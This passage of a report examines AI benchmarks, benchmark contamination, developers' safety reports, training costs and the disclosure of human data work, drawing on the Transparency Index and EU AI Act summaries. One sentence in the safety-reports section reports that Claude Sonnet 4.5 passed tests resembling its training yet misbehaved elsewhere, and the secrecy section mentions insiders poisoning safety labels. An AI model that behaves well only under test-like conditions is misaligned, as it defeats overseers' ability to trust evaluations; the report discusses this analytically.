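They conclude that a simple average may push developers towards questions that fine-tuning can improve cheaply. But by their own formula, developers should put more effort into cheap improvements if those are worth as much as the others. The stronger objection is that the questions may not measure what people need. Haupt and colleagues compared the questions with a survey of 1,500 workers and found that they rarely involved the kinds of work people most wanted AI to help with.

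The costs are also based on a price of $0.0002 per fine-tuning example, which is far too little to pay a person to write an answer. At $10 an answer, examples would cost 50,000 times as much, and fine-tuning would almost certainly stop being the cheapest method for most of these questions. So the result applies to developers that train small models on machine-written examples.

### What benchmarks leave out

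A model may also score highly because its training data included the benchmark's questions. A developer could measure this overlap, but none of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index adequately disclosed it for its main model.

Keeping test questions secret makes it harder to train models on them, but buyers then have to trust whoever holds the questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of this arrangement and gives Scale AI's leaderboard as an example. Scale AI also sells training data. A company that both runs a leaderboard and sells training data could know what data a customer needs to buy to improve its score, even if the company never shares a question.

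Many jobs have no good benchmark. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to the tasks in 923 American occupations and found reasonable coverage of at least one task in only 208. It estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. The benchmarks test much of what lawyers do but hardly anything that legal secretaries do. Mercor calls the results provisional because 29 benchmarks are only a sample, and it would profit if developers paid to fill the gaps. Still, an employer of court clerks would probably have to design its own test.

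### Developers' own safety reports

Developers publish much more about what their models can do than about what could go wrong. In the Transparency Index, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their main model's capabilities, but only four tested its risks before release and published the results when they released it. Three published evidence of how well their safety measures worked. Only IBM gave enough detail for others to repeat its risk tests.

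Wan and colleagues' explanation is that capability scores help sell the model, while a published list of risks could help someone who sues the company. A developer that finds a problem and reports it may therefore look worse than one that never checked.

Developers also decide when to report and which models to report on. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes criticism of Google for delaying its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's document for Llama 4 was short on detail, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model".

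Even a timely, detailed report can miss misbehaviour, because a model can pass a test that resembles its training and still misbehave elsewhere, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. An outside evaluator who writes new tests could catch this, if the developer grants access early enough for the results to affect the release. Five of the 13 companies named the outside parties they had hired to assess risks.

### Comparing models fairly

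Because good measures of shaping are scarce, people often compare models by size or by the computing used to train them. These figures leave out much of what determines how well a model works. The smallest InstructGPT, for example, beat the full GPT-3. The three models in the ArenaHard experiment had the same size, pretraining and number of fine-tuning steps, yet one won more than twice as often as another.

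IBM told Wan and colleagues that Granite 3 8B cost about $10 million, which shows how little one can learn from a single training run.

| Part of the work | Cost |
|---|---|
| Processing data | $4 million |
| Searching for good training settings | $2 million |
| Final pretraining run | $2 million |
| Post-training and its experiments | $2 million |

In IBM's figures, the final pretraining run accounts for 20% of the spending, and the figures don't show how much went to people who wrote or judged data. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, published their total cost or the computing used in their final run, so comparisons with other models have to rely on outside estimates.

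A test score reflects both the base model and the shaping, and it doesn't show how much each contributed. Suppose model A scores 70 after $5 million of shaping, and model B scores 60 after $500,000. A may have the better base model, or B might reach 75 with A's budget. This matters most for small developers and universities, because a weak result from them may only mean they couldn't afford much shaping.

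It also matters for safety, because a regulator who tests an open-weight model as released may underestimate what it can do after someone else improves it, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5.

The right comparison depends on what someone wants to know. To compare two base models, a researcher should tune both with the same data and put the same effort into finding good settings for each. To compare two sets of training data, the researcher should use the same base model for both, as Singh and colleagues did. A buyer can just test the finished products on the work they will be used for. In every case, the testing conditions should match. A difference in conditions may be why Cursor and Moonshot reported different scores for Kimi K2.5 on the same benchmark.

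### What developers publish about human data

Three of the Transparency Index's questions concern paid human work: where a developer gets its new human-made data, what instructions it gives, and how it treats the workers. For full marks on the last question, a developer has to state what the workers earn, name any country where at least a quarter of them live, and describe their protections.

These questions are among 12 about how developers obtain data, on which the average score was 31%. IBM got all 12 points, Google four, Anthropic three, OpenAI one, and xAI, Mistral and Midjourney none. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* shows that Google scored zero on all three questions about human work. Google described guidelines it had helped develop, which include paying every worker more than the local living wage, but gave no pay figures or locations. OpenAI gave no information on instructions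 or working conditions, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

A developer can earn the Index's point for working conditions by admitting that it doesn't know what they are. That is a reasonable way to score openness, and "we don't know" may often be the honest answer when a vendor does the hiring. But a developer's score could rise through better disclosure alone, even if workers are treated no better.

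Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the test, since 55 of the 100 questions were new and some of the others became stricter. The index also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

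The European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025, and penalties for breaking the rules began a year later. The duty applies whether or not a developer has signed the accompanying Code of Practice, which explains one way to comply with the Act. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing some of the documentation they keep.

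These summaries can be very general. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act public summary of training content* puts the amount of text at "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest of three size bands, and lists "human-generated text" along with public, partner and synthetic data. This shows that people wrote some of the text for GPT-5.2, but not how much they wrote or what they earned. Wan and colleagues expect the summaries to make training data somewhat less opaque, but say that the Act requires little public disclosure from these developers.

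### Disclosure and secrecy

Google's main argument for secrecy is that detailed information about training data "provides a roadmap for attackers", who could use it to reconstruct the data or tamper with it. This is plausible for some of the information sought for the Index. Someone who knew which vendor labelled dangerous requests could apply for a job there and submit bad labels, and someone who read the labelling instructions might find cases they don't cover. The argument is much less plausible for the workers' average hourly pay, which has no obvious use to an attacker.

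Developers also want to keep their plans from competitors, which is reportedly why several stopped using Scale AI after Meta's investment. A published list of spending by profession could reveal much the same information. Copyright lawsuits create a third motive, which has less to do with the public interest. Wan and colleagues point out that these lawsuits give developers a reason to say as little as possible about their data.

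Disclosing labour and pay would let buyers see how much expert work went into a model's medical answers, so they could better judge whether to pay more for the model. Workers could compare rates across vendors more easily, and researchers could measure the cost of shaping a model instead of inferring it from vendors' revenue.

Disclosure has limits as a guide to quality. If buyers started to reward developers for hours of human work, some would buy cheap labour to raise the number they report. The number of hours is most useful alongside evidence of what the work achieved, such as results on tests that the developer didn't choose.

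A reasonable compromise would be for developers to publish summary figures some months after a model's release: hours worked, the range of pay, the main countries where the work was done, and the share of work the developer rejected. Regulators or auditors could see the instructions and the vendors' names in confidence. A disclosure rule would also have to cover vendors, because a developer can't report wages that its vendor refuses to disclose.
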